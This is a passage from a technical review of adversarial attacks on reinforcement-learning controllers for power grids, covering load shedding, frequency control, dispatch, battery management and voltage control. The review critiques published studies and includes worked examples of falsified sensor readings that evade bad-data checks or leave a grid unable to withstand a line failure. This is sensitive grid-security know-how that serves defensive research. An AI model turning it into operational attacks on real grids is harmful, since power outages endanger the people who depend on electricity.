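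The untargeted attacks greatly reduced the agent's reward without delaying recovery. The reward also penalizes dropped load, so these attacks may have made the agent cut off more customers than it needed to. Wan and colleagues do not report how much load the agent shed, and none of their four indicators would count a needless outage as harm. An attacker could cause such outages deliberately, and the bad recovery ratio would still be excellent if voltage recovered because the agent had disconnected a whole district.

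The size of the reward loss under the targeted attacks is less informative than it seems. Vu and colleagues, whose agent sheds load at the same three buses of the same test grid, set the penalty for missing the four-second deadline at 1,000 per step. If Wan and colleagues used that figure too, 15 to 25 penalised steps would account for the entire extra loss. The total would then depend on how soon the simulator stops a failed run, which it does once voltage has been below the curve for more than four seconds. The share of faults after which voltage missed the deadline would be more useful, but Wan and colleagues do not report it.

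#### How strong is the attacker, and how necessary is the agent?

The reported change of 0.060 is hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues define it as an $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the readings. By that definition the attack is very small, because the 0.060 is spread over seven readings at each of several time steps. If the figure is instead an average per reading, each voltage could be off by 0.06 p.u., which is more than the difference between the voltages required at the second and third deadlines on the recovery curve. Their method keeps each false reading within basic voltage and load limits, but they leave the physical constraints of the power system to future work.

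The attacker may also have more access than someone who tampers with a data link. The agent's input contains readings from several recent steps, and the attack as formulated can change any of them at each step. A voltage received half a second ago could therefore have one value in one step and a different value in the next. An attacker on the data link can change only readings that have not yet arrived. Rewriting earlier ones would require access to the computer that stores them, and an operator could detect the change by comparing successive inputs.

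Wan and colleagues do not report how the grid behaves after the same faults with no agent. An attack that suppresses all load shedding leaves the grid roughly as it would be without a shedding scheme, so the damage depends on how much the grid needed shedding after that fault. If voltage would have stayed below the curve 40% of the time without shedding, the strongest attack disabled the agent almost completely, but if the figure would have been 90%, the agent still helped a good deal under attack.

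The attack also works only if a fault occurs while it is running and the agent is the grid's only protection. Conventional protection uses a relay at each substation that drops load in steps when the local voltage falls below a threshold. Vu and colleagues note that these relays are fast but shed more load than necessary because they do not coordinate with one another. The relays also use no readings from other substations, so an attacker who falsifies data in transit cannot affect them. An operator who kept them as a backup would shed some load unnecessarily during an attack but probably would not lose the whole grid. Wan and colleagues did not include relays in the comparison.

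The researchers reused the false readings against the PPO and DQN agents, where the effect was weaker but still large. They also tested two defences that use the agent's recent readings.

### Falsified readings in load-frequency control

Few researchers have published attacks on learned frequency controllers. Most work on false data in load-frequency control concerns conventional controllers, and often the attacker is the one using learning. For example, *On the Use of Reinforcement Learning for Attacking and Defending Load Frequency Control* (Mohamed and Kundur, 2023) uses deep reinforcement learning to find vulnerabilities in the control loop.

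A conventional load-frequency controller works from the area control error,

$$ACE = \Delta P_{tie} + \beta\,\Delta f,$$

where $\beta$ converts a frequency deviation into the power needed to correct it. A proportional-integral (PI) controller responds to the present error and to its running total. Because the total keeps growing while any error remains, the controller keeps adjusting the generators until the error reads zero.

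This makes a PI controller easy to mislead. Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 Hz to the frequency reading of an isolated area. The controller lowers generation until the reading shows no deviation, at which point the true frequency is 0.1 Hz too low. The whole falsification ends up in the grid. With two connected areas that have the same $\beta$, let the attacker add $\delta$ to the reading in area 2 only. Once everything has settled, both areas share one frequency, and both control errors read zero:

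$$\Delta P + \beta\,\Delta f = 0, \qquad -\Delta P + \beta\,(\Delta f + \delta) = 0.$$

Adding the equations gives $\Delta f = -\delta/2$, and the flow between the areas is wrong by $\beta\delta/2$. The false reading in the second area therefore shifts the first area's frequency by half the size of the error, even though the first area's sensors are accurate. A learned controller's neural network counts as an added weakness only if the controller does worse than this.

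#### Random noise on a three-area grid

*Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems* (Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, 2026) describes the most detailed published attack on a learned frequency controller. The study divides the 39-bus grid into three areas with one agent each. The agents trained together, using networks that scored every area's readings and actions. In operation, each agent acts only on its own area's frequency deviation, tie-line flow, turbine power, the running total of the area control error and its rate of change. The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

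The attacker added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to the frequency and tie-line readings in area 1. Dini and colleagues report that control deteriorated severely in area 1 and also worsened in the other two areas, although their readings were accurate. The effect lasted for several seconds after the attack ended at 60 seconds. They attribute this to the running total in the agent's input, which still contained errors accumulated during the attack. Resetting the total after the attack might shorten the disturbance, but the operator would first have to know that an attack had taken place.

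Dini and colleagues plot the frequency but do not give the size of its excursion in hertz or state the unit of the noise. If the 0.02 is in per unit, the typical false reading on a 60-hertz grid is off by 1.2 Hz, more than twice the deviation at which Haider and colleagues' relays act, and any controller acting on that reading would respond violently. If the 0.02 is in hertz, the noise is no larger than the everyday fluctuations that governors correct, and a severe effect from it would be a serious finding about the network. The paper cites the rule that larger perturbations are more likely to fail bad-data detection, but they did not run the noisy readings through such a check. In either unit, noise that jumps to a new value ten times a second would look strange beside the smooth curve of a real frequency.

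Dini and colleagues explain the vulnerability by noting that, for small errors, the change in an agent's command is approximately the error in the readings multiplied by the agent's sensitivity (the Jacobian of the network), which can be very large in a deep network. The same formula applies to a PI controller, whose sensitivity is its gains. Measuring both sensitivities on the same grid would have shown whether the network amplified the noise more, but they report neither the sensitivity of their agents nor a test with a PI controller. Their noise is also random, which other experiments use as a baseline for a computed attack. A computed attack might do much more harm, and they describe how to calculate one, but they use it only to retrain the agents.

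#### Three studies known by their abstracts

The abstracts of other papers describe more attacks but give no figures. In *Load Frequency Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker disturbs the frequency measurement of a single area. *Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks a learned version of the standard controller. It assumes an attacker of limited capability who estimates gradients from queries, as in Chen and colleagues' voltage experiment.

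*A Hybrid Monotonic Neural Network Approach for Multi-Area Power System Load Frequency Control* (2024) uses FGSM on several areas of the 39-bus grid. Its controller is a neural network with a built-in constraint that a larger deviation never produces a weaker correction. This rules out some of the erratic behaviour that makes networks easy to attack. It does not protect against false readings, because the network must still respond to the deviation it receives.

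All three papers, like that of Dini and colleagues, propose a hardened controller. To show that hardening helps, researchers need an undefended controller that performs badly under attack, so they have little reason to ask whether a well-tuned PI controller would have performed just as badly.

### Learned controllers as the protection

Other researchers propose learning as a defense against false data. In *DRL2FC*, Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou (2024) trained a deep Q-network on a two-area model that includes attacks. The agent reads frequency deviations and tie-line flows, and outputs generation commands. They compared it with three conventional controllers: a tuned PID (a PI controller that also responds to the error's rate of change), a linear-quadratic regulator (which applies fixed gains computed from a linear model), and a model predictive controller.

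They simulate three events:

1. Demand in area 1 rises by 0.01 p.u., and the attacker then adds a constant 0.01 p.u. to the frequency reading in area 2.
2. The attacker adds a coordinated pulse to the tie-line readings of both areas.
3. Demand rises by 0.02 p.u. while the attacker adds a steadily growing error to the command that area 1 receives.

When only demand changed, the learned controller performed about as well as the conventional ones. Dimitropoulos and colleagues report that, under attack, the conventional controllers failed to keep the frequency deviation at zero, while the learned controller brought it back. They plot this for the first event only and give no values in hertz.

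The arithmetic above explains why the conventional controllers failed in that event. With equal areas and integral action, a false 0.01 p.u. in one area's reading leaves the true frequency 0.005 p.u. too low, or 0.25 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. Tuning the gains does not change this error, because the controller still acts on the false reading. A controller can do better only if it recognises that the reading is false.

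The learned controller might manage this if one agent reads both areas, as the paper's description suggests. Two connected areas cannot have different frequencies for long while the flow between them stays constant, so a lasting gap of 0.01 p.u. between their readings shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. An agent trained only on attacks in area 2 could have learned to rely on area 1's reading. The paper does not report how the attacks in training differed from those in the test. If they were the same, the result may not carry over to an attack on area 1. An attacker who raised both frequency readings by 0.01 p.u. would remove the discrepancy, leaving nothing in the agent's input to reveal the attack.

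An agent can learn to distrust a sensor only if its training reward is computed from the true frequency. A reward computed from the falsified reading would teach it the same mistake that the PID controller makes. A simulator provides the true frequency, but an operator who kept training the agent on a live grid would have only the measurements.

Two related designs rely less on learning. In *Load frequency control based on reinforcement learning for microgrids under false data attacks*, an observer based on a model of the grid estimates the true state and the false data, and the learned controller uses those estimates. *Smart Frequency Control of Cyber-Physical Power System Under False Data Injection Attacks* puts an estimator, a detector and an observer in front of a separate controller, and reinforcement learning only selects that controller's settings. Good results from either design would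 be stronger evidence for the observers than for learned policies.

The attack studies and the protection studies don't contradict each other, because their agents trained on different data. An agent trained only on accurate readings learns to rely on them, but training on falsified readings can teach it when to discount them. Neither kind of study shows whether an operator is safer with a learned controller than with a PI controller. Dini and colleagues did not test a conventional controller, and Dimitropoulos and colleagues used simple step, pulse and ramp attacks rather than false readings computed to exploit the learned network. A fair test would run both controllers against both kinds of attack, on the same grid and with the same limits.

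### Learned and conventional control under the same attacker

Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control of Islanded Inverter-based AC Microgrids*, come closest to that test, though for voltage. They simulated a 380-volt microgrid with four generators, cut off from the main grid, in five-millisecond steps. A secondary controller corrects the voltage and frequency errors that the generators' droop rules leave. They compared two learned voltage controllers, trained with PPO and A2C, with a conventional controller and a version of it designed to withstand attacks. The conventional controller shares readings between neighbouring generators, while the hardened version in effect uses only local ones.

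The attacker is also an agent, trained for 20,000 episodes to cause the largest voltage deviations. It can shift every voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u. and every frequency reading by up to 0.6 Hz. The table shows the largest voltage deviation in p.u., averaged over generators and runs. The first column shows the result for an attacker trained against the controller under test. The second shows the worst result among four attackers, each trained against a different one of the controllers.

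| Controller under attack | Attacker trained against it | Worst of the four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.166 | 0.169 |
| Conventional, hardened | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Learned, A2C | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| Learned, PPO | 0.048 | 0.066 |

The learned controllers did better in every comparison, and even random false readings harmed the standard conventional controller more than the trained attackers harmed the learned ones. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on the 6-bus and 39-bus grids, where the learned agents lost far more than the planner.

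Shereen and colleagues suggest that the learned controllers act more randomly, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn how to exploit them. The second column supports this, since the learned controllers were harmed more by attackers trained against the conventional controllers than by attackers trained against them directly. The first column therefore understates how vulnerable the learned controllers are, because the attackers built for them had not found the most harmful readings. A stronger search might narrow the gap further.

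The structure of the controllers may also matter. The conventional controllers keep adjusting their output for as long as they measure an error, like the PI controller above, so a false 0.1 p.u. should produce at least a similar error in the true voltage. The learned controllers set the voltage reference directly from the present and previous readings, so they can pass on only part of the error, as the droop rule did on the one-bus feeder. The measured slopes fit this explanation, since the true deviation grew by more than each increase in the voltage budget under the conventional controllers and by less under the learned ones. If this is the cause, the advantage comes from weak feedback rather than from learning, and an engineer could obtain some of it by weakening a conventional controller, though this would increase errors in normal operation.

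The experiment provides little evidence about frequency, because a conventional controller handles frequency in all four cases and the damage measure covers only voltage. Each run also lasts 1.2 seconds, with the secondary controller active for the last second, so the slow swings that threaten large grids cannot develop.

Two abstracts report attacks that destabilized microgrids with learned controllers. In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026), falsified measurements and altered voltage references each caused instability on a 14-bus microgrid with six inverters, although the controller worked well under normal conditions. In *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control*, attacks that disrupted several channels at once caused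 transient instability in both voltage and frequency. Large sensor falsifications completely blinded the controller but were easier for operators to detect, while subtler ones degraded control and evaded conventional monitoring.

Neither abstract mentions testing a conventional controller under the same attacks. Altering a voltage reference would also disturb a conventional controller, because it bypasses the controller's decision. The results do show that falsified data can destabilise a learned microgrid controller. Shereen and colleagues' one-second runs would have been too short to rule this out.

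## Simulated attacks on dispatch and microgrid energy management

A dispatch agent acts every few minutes to every hour, so misleading it seldom threatens the grid within seconds. The harm accumulates more slowly, as energy ends up in the wrong place or runs out at the wrong time, and its severity depends on what else can supply the power. For example, an isolated microgrid might have 40 kWh left in its battery, a 10 kW diesel generator, and four evening hours of 20 kW demand ahead. If the generator starts at once, it and the battery can just cover the 80 kWh of demand. If an attacker makes the battery appear to hold 80 kWh, the agent may leave the generator off to save fuel. The battery is then empty after two hours, and for the remaining two the generator can meet only half the demand. With a connection to the main grid, the microgrid would buy the missing 20 kWh and nobody would lose power.

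Most of this risk comes from false forecasts, prices and battery charge readings. A demand forecast that is too low, or a solar forecast that is too high, leaves too little generation ready. A false price can make the agent charge storage when power is expensive. Bad-data detection does little to catch these errors, because no physical equation ties tomorrow's demand or price to today's readings. An operator could separately check a battery's reported charge against a running tally of the energy going in and out.

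### Dispatch attacks that must pass the bad-data check

Security-constrained optimal power flow is the form of dispatch in which no line may overload even after a failure. Velloso and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Combining Deep Learning and Optimization for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, write that operators solve this problem repeatedly every day for a set of possible failures. They add that including the automatic response of generators makes the optimisation very large and difficult, which is the reason for training a neural network to produce the schedule directly.

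Zeng and colleagues attacked learned agents for this problem, the winning models of three L2RPN competitions (2019, WCCI 2020 and NeurIPS 2020). In their targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong decision in advance and looks for falsified readings that produce it. The readings must also satisfy the grid's nonlinear equations, so that the operator's bad-data check raises no alarm. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the attack significantly influenced the agents' decisions, evaded the check and severely affected operation.

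In a small example, two regions each consume 100 MW and are connected by two identical lines, each with a limit of 60 MW. Power costs $20 per MWh in region A and $50 in region B. The lines could carry 120 MW together, but the security constraint limits the flow to 60 MW so that either line can carry all of it if the other fails. Region A therefore generates 160 MW and region B 40 MW.

| | Secure schedule | After the attack, as reported | After the attack, in reality |
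|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in A and B (MW) | 100 and 100 | 120 and 80 | 100 and 100 |
| Generation in A and B (MW) | 160 and 40 | 180 and 20 | 180 and 20 |
| Flow from A to B (MW) | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Flow on one line if the other fails (MW) | 60 | 60 | 80 |

If an attacker moved 20 MW of reported demand from B to A and changed nothing else, each region would show a 20 MW mismatch, which the check could catch. To pass the check, the attacker must also lower the reported flow on both lines, which requires access to more meters. Because generation and consumption have to balance, the attacker cannot remove demand from the total without also falsifying generator output, but can still report demand in the wrong region.

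In this example, the agent's observations show spare room on the lines, so it shifts 20 MW to the cheaper region. The hourly cost falls from $5,200 to $4,600, and each line carries 40 MW, well under its limit. The damage appears only when one line fails and the other must carry a third more than its limit. A study that measured only cost and present overloads would record this attack as an improvement, so studies of attacks on security-constrained dispatch need to count the failures that the schedule can no longer withstand.

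Under the same cap on each reading, requiring false data to pass the check can only reduce the worst damage or leave it unchanged, because an attacker who ignores the check could use the same data. A successful attack under this constraint is still better evidence of a real weakness than a more damaging one limited only in size, since the check might discard the unconstrained data before it reached the agent. The abstract does not compare Zeng and colleagues' attack with an unconstrained one, so it is unknown how much strength the attack lost by having to pass the check. The L2RPN competitions are mainly about topology, so the result may apply more to line switching and substation splitting than to generator set-points.

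### A learned battery controller in one building

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) comes closest to measuring how much an attack weakens when the altered inputs must look plausible, though on a much smaller system. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah trained agents to charge and discharge the battery of a single building in CityLearn, a simulator of building energy use that runs on recorded data from California homes. Each hour for a year, the agent reads 31 values, including weather, prices and carbon intensity (with forecasts for some of these), solar output, consumption and battery charge. The attacker can read the agent's network and alter these inputs.

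The figures below are relative to the same building without a learned controller, which scores 1. Ramping measures how sharply demand changes from hour to hour. The PPO agent chooses among 20 fixed battery actions, while the SAC agent can choose any rate of charge or discharge.

| Agent and attack | Grid electricity used | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no attack | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
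| PPO, any wrong action (weaker of two methods) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| PPO, charge and discharge swapped | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| PPO, worst action at every step | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |
| SAC, any wrong action | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| SAC, charge and discharge swapped | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 |

The attack in the second row changed about 99% of the PPO agent's actions but hardly raised consumption, because most of the new actions were close to the old ones. The share of changed actions would therefore overstate the danger. Making the agent charge when it would otherwise have discharged did more harm, and this happened to the SAC agent in 95.7% of hours, compared with 26.1% for PPO. The two agents perform about equally well without an attack. PPO is plausibly more resilient because it chooses among fixed actions, and a small perturbation cannot switch its choice unless two actions were already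 almost tied.

The worst-action attack tripled consumption but would be easy to notice, because it needed changes about ten times as large as those in the untargeted attacks and shifted temperature readings by several degrees every hour. The tripling probably reflects how the simulator counts energy. A battery that swings between full charge and full discharge loses only part of the energy it handles, so the measure presumably adds up the power drawn from the grid without subtracting the power sent back.

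The swapped-action rows also overstate what a careful attacker could do. The attacker could change each input by up to 0.05, and most inputs ran from 0 to 1. Solar output and net consumption were on a different scale, so the same allowance let the attacker change them by many times their actual value. Broda-Milian and colleagues then built a more plausible version of the attack, which changed most inputs by at most 0.03, limited changes to net consumption much more tightly, and left solar output and the time of day alone. It also kept every value within its normal range, so that sunlight, for instance, could not become negative.

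This attack added 0.085 to the SAC agent's electricity score, an increase of nearly 10%, and 0.273 to its daily-peak score. It added 0.025 and 0.06 to the PPO agent's scores, respectively. If the SAC agent's electricity score started near 0.88, as its similar performance suggests, the cruder attack had added about 0.36 to it, so this attack had roughly a quarter of the effect. Part of that drop comes from the smaller allowance. Banning impossible values alone removed more than a third of the extra consumption, more than either of the other two restrictions. Even under the plausible attack, the building probably still used less grid electricity than it would have without the agent.

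It is doubtful that even this version would escape notice. Broda-Milian and colleagues used a statistical test that compares two sets of data. It could not distinguish the false readings from the true ones, but it clearly distinguished their hour-to-hour changes. An operator would find the attack harder to detect, because the test used the true readings for comparison and a whole year of data. The limits on this attack also differ from Zeng and colleagues' constraint. A building has few redundant meters, so checks on range and rate of change replace the grid's equations, and an attack that passes one kind of check may not pass the other.

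An attacker without access to the agent's network could use only a record of past readings and actions to train an imitation of the agent, then use the imitation to calculate false readings. Changing the readings by up to about 0.13 this way erased the PPO agent's energy savings, and about 0.06 was enough for SAC. Random noise of up to 0.2 had no significant effect on consumption, so the harm came from how the false readings were calculated.

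CityLearn does not model power lines, so these results include no overloads or voltage violations. Broda-Milian and colleagues acknowledge that a blackout would require an attack on many buildings or on a very large consumer. They cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of demand could, with the right timing, start cascading failures. An attacker would have to mislead a great many battery agents at once to do the same through them.

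### Other attacks on learned energy management

Detailed figures beyond this building are scarce. Chen and colleagues come closest to attacking ordinary dispatch, since their agents set generator output as well as voltage equipment. The attacks that caused the large losses described earlier did not affect all of the agents' decisions equally. On the 39-bus grid, they hardly changed the active power of two generators, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. If those generators were already at their limits, a false reading would have had to change the agent's preferred output a great deal before the actual output moved. Chen and colleagues report results in reward, not the extra cost in money.

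The abstracts of two other studies describe harm only in general terms, without giving an attack budget, a cost increase or a count of violations. In *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2021) presented what they believed was the first attack on a learned controller for demand response, in which customers shift their consumption to suit the grid. They searched for the inputs whose falsification matters most, which is useful because an operator can protect a few data feeds better than all of them. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Tan and Su (2026) attacked several agents that jointly dispatch a distribution grid, and they report that their defence mitigates the attacks effectively.

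*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* concerns tampering during training. The agent sets electricity prices for a group of microgrids and learns from the data that their controllers return. If a small fraction of those controllers send data altered to reverse the direction of the learning step, the agent learns much more slowly, and with larger changes it runs at a loss. Customers, who both produce and consume power, pay more, use their batteries less and have higher peaks. An attacker would need access only to some of the sites that supply training data, not to the finished agent. After training, only agents that keep learning from outside data would be exposed to this attack, not those with frozen policies.

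Some studies whose titles mention attacks mainly propose a controller. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Distributed Economic Dispatch Considering Network attacks and Uncertain Costs* presents a dispatch algorithm with a safety objective because earlier distributed algorithms ignored network attacks. It does not show how badly an ordinary learned dispatcher would fail. In *Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender-Attacker Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Chan and colleagues train a dispatch agent against an attacking agent under N-k security, which extends the N-1 rule to the loss of any k components. They address weather disasters and uncertain operation, not falsified readings.

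### When reinforcement learning is the attacker

Two further experiments are similar but target conventional controllers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm* (Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack on an optimiser that runs a small microgrid with solar panels, one battery, three households and a connection to the main grid. Every hour, the optimiser receives perfect forecasts for the next 24 hours and decides whether to use the battery, which must stay between 75% and 100% full. A learned attacker falsifies only the battery's reported charge. The table gives the microgrid's cost over 48 hours, averaged over ten runs.

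| True charge at the start | No attack | False charge within 5% of the true one | Any false charge from 75% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $3.62 | $3.95 | $4.13 |
| 80% | $2.74 | $3.41 | $3.83 |
| 85% | $2.48 | $2.97 | $4.41 |
| 90% | $1.87 | $2.47 | $4.60 |
| 95% | $1.58 | $1.74 | $4.65 |
| 100% | $1.06 | $1.45 | $4.75 |

The largest cost increase, 348%, amounts to only $3.69 over two days. It occurs when the battery starts full and the attacker reports it as nearly empty (76% on average). The optimiser then holds the battery in reserve, at 100% throughout, and buys power in the evening. The resulting cost of about $4.75 is therefore roughly what the microgrid would pay without a battery, which is a natural ceiling on this kind of damage. The main grid covers every shortfall, so no household loses power.

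Reinforcement learning may add little to this attack. Neal and colleagues found that the attackers generally reported the lowest charge they could, a result they concede may seem intuitive. They did not compare the attacker with a simple rule of always reporting 75%, which might have done as well. They also used the same two days of demand and sunshine in every experiment, so the attacker never faced unfamiliar conditions.

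None of this is direct evidence about learned dispatch. The optimiser stops discharging because it has a hard rule against going below 75% and treats the reported charge as true. A learned agent has no such rule unless its designers add one. It might respond less to a false charge reading because it also relies on the time of day and the price, or it might respond erratically to a small change that the optimiser would ignore. Broda-Milian and colleagues' results do not show which is more likely, because they measured consumption instead of cost and let the attacker alter many inputs at once.

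*Destabilizing attack and robust defense for inverter-based microgrids* studies an attack further from dispatch, in which the attacker alters the inverters' droop gains. This can cause growing swings like those on the one-bus feeder with the steeper droop rule. In simulations of a microgrid with four inverters and a 123-bus grid with ten, reinforcement learning searches for the least effort needed to make the grid unstable. The weakness is in the inverters' own settings, which operate below dispatch and much faster, so a microgrid with those gains could become unstable whether a neural network, an optimiser or a person had set its schedule.

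## Experiments with compromised agents in shared voltage control

Most voltage-control experiments on distribution grids tested attacks on a central agent that reads measurements from the whole feeder and sets its devices. Researchers also divide this job among several agents, so an attacker may compromise only one of them. The harm then depends partly on how the others respond.

One reason to divide voltage control among several agents is that, as Wang and colleagues point out, householders and businesses own the solar inverters while a separate company owns the wires. Division also makes sense because every inverter affects every voltage on the feeder, but the effect shrinks with distance. Some designs therefore use one agent per zone. *Attention Enabled Multi-Agent DRL for Decentralized Volt-VAR Control of Active Distribution System* groups buses by how strongly reactive power at one moves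 the voltage at another, then gives each group an agent.

In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the network owner collects the loads, solar output, reactive power and voltages in a region and sends them to every agent there. Each agent then chooses how much of its inverter's spare capacity to use for reactive power:

$$q = a\sqrt{s_{\max}^2 - p^2},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the inverter's rating, $p$ is its present solar output and $a$ is the agent's choice, negative to absorb reactive power. A 10 kVA inverter producing 8 kW has 6 kvar available. At 10 kW it has none, so an attacker who took it over at that moment could do nothing with its reactive power.

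All agents receive the same reward, which combines the average voltage penalty across the feeder with a small penalty for reactive power. They usually train together but operate separately, like the frequency agents on the three-area grid. During training, a network called a critic scores every agent's readings and actions. *Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (2020) keeps the training in a control centre, which sends updated policies to the local controllers.

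Agents trained this way learn to rely on one another. Suppose midday sun lifts a voltage to 1.07 p.u., and two inverters can each move it by up to 0.03. They may learn to lower it by 0.02 each, which brings it to 1.03. If an attacker makes one inverter raise the voltage by 0.03 while the other still lowers it by 0.02, the voltage reaches 1.08. Even at full capacity, the other inverter could only bring it back to 1.07, which is above the limit. A fair test of the remaining agents should therefore compare them with the best result their equipment allows.

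### Three ways to compromise an agent

An attacker can falsify one agent's observations. The other agents still have accurate readings and can partly correct the result.

An experiment that takes over an agent's actions bypasses that agent's trained policy, as altering a central agent's commands does. It therefore tests the other agents and the grid.

An attacker can alter messages between agents only if the agents exchange data. In the microgrid that Shereen and colleagues simulated, each learned agent reads only its own generator's voltage and frequency, so there are no messages to alter. Under the conventional controller, a false reading at one generator also enters its neighbours' calculations. Taher and Sarwat identify reliance on shared measurements and communication as the weak point of learned microgrid control.

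The categories overlap in Wang and colleagues' simulator, where the regional data feed is effectively a message. If someone altered the feed at its source, every agent in the region would receive the same false data. The 141-bus grid has 22 agents in 9 regions, so one falsified feed would mislead two or three agents on average.

### The 2025 study of cooperative agents

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest robustness study to include voltage control. It covers 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robotic hands, drone swarms, road traffic and voltage control. The three voltage tasks use Wang and colleagues' simulator.

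| Grid | Agents | Regions | Loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-bus | 6 | 4 | 32 |
| 141-bus | 22 | 9 | 84 |
| 322-bus | 38 | 22 | 337 |

Li and colleagues trained teams of agents without disturbances, using MADDPG and two multi-agent relatives of PPO, MAPPO and HAPPO. They then froze the agents and exposed them to 13 disturbances.

Six of these disturbances falsified observations. The attacker used random noise, a gradient method with full knowledge of the policy, or a trained adversary, and applied each either to all agents with a budget of 0.1 or to one agent with a budget of 0.2. Another six altered actions, using random choices, the choices that looked worst at that step, or a trained adversary. The last changed the environment's settings.

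On large grids, the single-agent attacks are much smaller overall than the attacks on all agents. If the budget applies to each agent's readings, the total for an attack on all agents is 0.6 in the 33-bus case and 3.8 in the 322-bus case, while the total for an attack on one agent is 0.2 in both. Li and colleagues give the budget without a unit, so it is as hard to interpret as Chung and Zhang's limit of 0.1.

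For attacks on actions, the budget is the probability that the adversary controls the agent at a given step. At a budget of 0.2, the agent follows the adversary in about one step in five and its own policy otherwise. A hijacked inverter would follow the attacker all the time, so this test is milder than a real takeover. According to the appendix, however, the trained adversary controls a single agent with probability 1. This conflicts with the general description and would mean that the adversary acts about five times as often as in the other single-agent tests.

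The environment disturbance is harder to interpret for voltage because it changes the upper and lower voltage limits as well as changing solar output and demand by up to 30%. The upper limit can range from 0.705 to 1.305 p.u. and the lower from 0.65 to 1.25 p.u. If the two are drawn independently, the lower limit exceeds the upper in about 41% of draws, and no voltage can satisfy both. Li and colleagues report the worst of 50 runs. If the reward uses the altered limits, that run may reflect impossible limits as much as poor control.

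#### Whether robustness carried over

Li and colleagues measured robustness as total reward while the disturbance continues, and resilience as total reward when a run starts from the disturbed state with no further interference. They did not count voltage violations, and their main statistical tests pool all 18 tasks, so the results describe cooperative agents in general better than they describe inverters.

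Teams that performed well in normal operation also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. MADDPG agents coped better with altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO agents coped better with falsified readings. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise added to its actions throughout training, which gives each agent some experience of partners that act unexpectedly. They attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO partly to their central critic, but this is less convincing because MADDPG also trains with one.

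Robustness to one kind of disturbance poorly predicted robustness to another. Results correlated significantly less across kinds of disturbance (observation, action and environment) than within a kind, and correlations between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents were also lower. Li and colleagues' test shows only that the correlations differ, not that these pairs are "uncorrelated", as they call them. A team that withstands false readings may still be somewhat better than average at withstanding altered actions.

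The evidence is stronger for the kind of disturbance than for the number of agents attacked. The published test on kinds uses 156 correlations, twice the 78 distinct pairs that 13 disturbances can form, so Li and colleagues probably counted each pair twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The statistic for robustness to different kinds would fall from 9.5 to about 4.7 and still be significant at the usual 5% level, but the statistic for one agent against all agents would fall from 4.4 to about 2.2 and no longer be significant.

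There is a physical reason to expect little carry-over in voltage control. Suppose an inverter corrects the voltage by a fixed fraction of the deviation it measures. In one case a hijacked neighbour raises the voltage by 0.04 p.u., and in the other the attacker adds 0.05 p.u. to the inverter's own reading. The table shows where the voltage settles in each case if it would otherwise be 1.00 p.u.

| Fraction pushed back | Hijacked neighbour | Own reading falsified |
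|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.040 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.032 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 | 1.025 | 0.981 |

An inverter that responds more strongly to its readings compensates better for a compromised neighbour, but it also passes on more of any false reading to the grid. An agent that ranks well in tests with a compromised neighbour can therefore rank badly in tests with false data, and vice versa, without any flaw in its neural network.

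In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting affected the results more than changing the algorithm. An attack's success against one trained team is therefore weak evidence that it would work against other teams trained with the same algorithm.

### Which inverter the attacker reaches

Li and colleagues group all single-agent attacks together, regardless of the agent's position. Position should matter on a radial feeder, because an inverter's effect on a bus is approximately proportional to the reactance of the path they share from the substation. Reactance is the part of the line's impedance that matters for reactive power. For a feeder with three buses in a row and equal line segments, the table gives the voltage change from one unit of reactive power, as a multiple of the change that one segment causes.

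| Location of the inverter | Bus 1 | Bus 2 | Bus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1, nearest the substation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bus 3, at the end | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A hijacked inverter at the last bus has three times as much effect on that bus as the same inverter would next to the substation, and twice the total effect across the feeder. An attacker therefore has reason to prefer remote inverters, unless those near the substation are much larger. Attacking a randomly chosen agent measures typical damage, so finding the worst case requires testing each agent in turn. Some designers of hardened inverter controllers already assume that position matters and train the system to identify the most influential agents.

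False readings complicate this ranking because an agent with little physical influence can still be useful to the attacker if its policy's output jumps at a particular reading, as the learned policy's did on the one-bus feeder. Only an experiment on the trained policies can show whether these jumps or physical influence have the larger effect.

### A malicious participant among rule-based inverters

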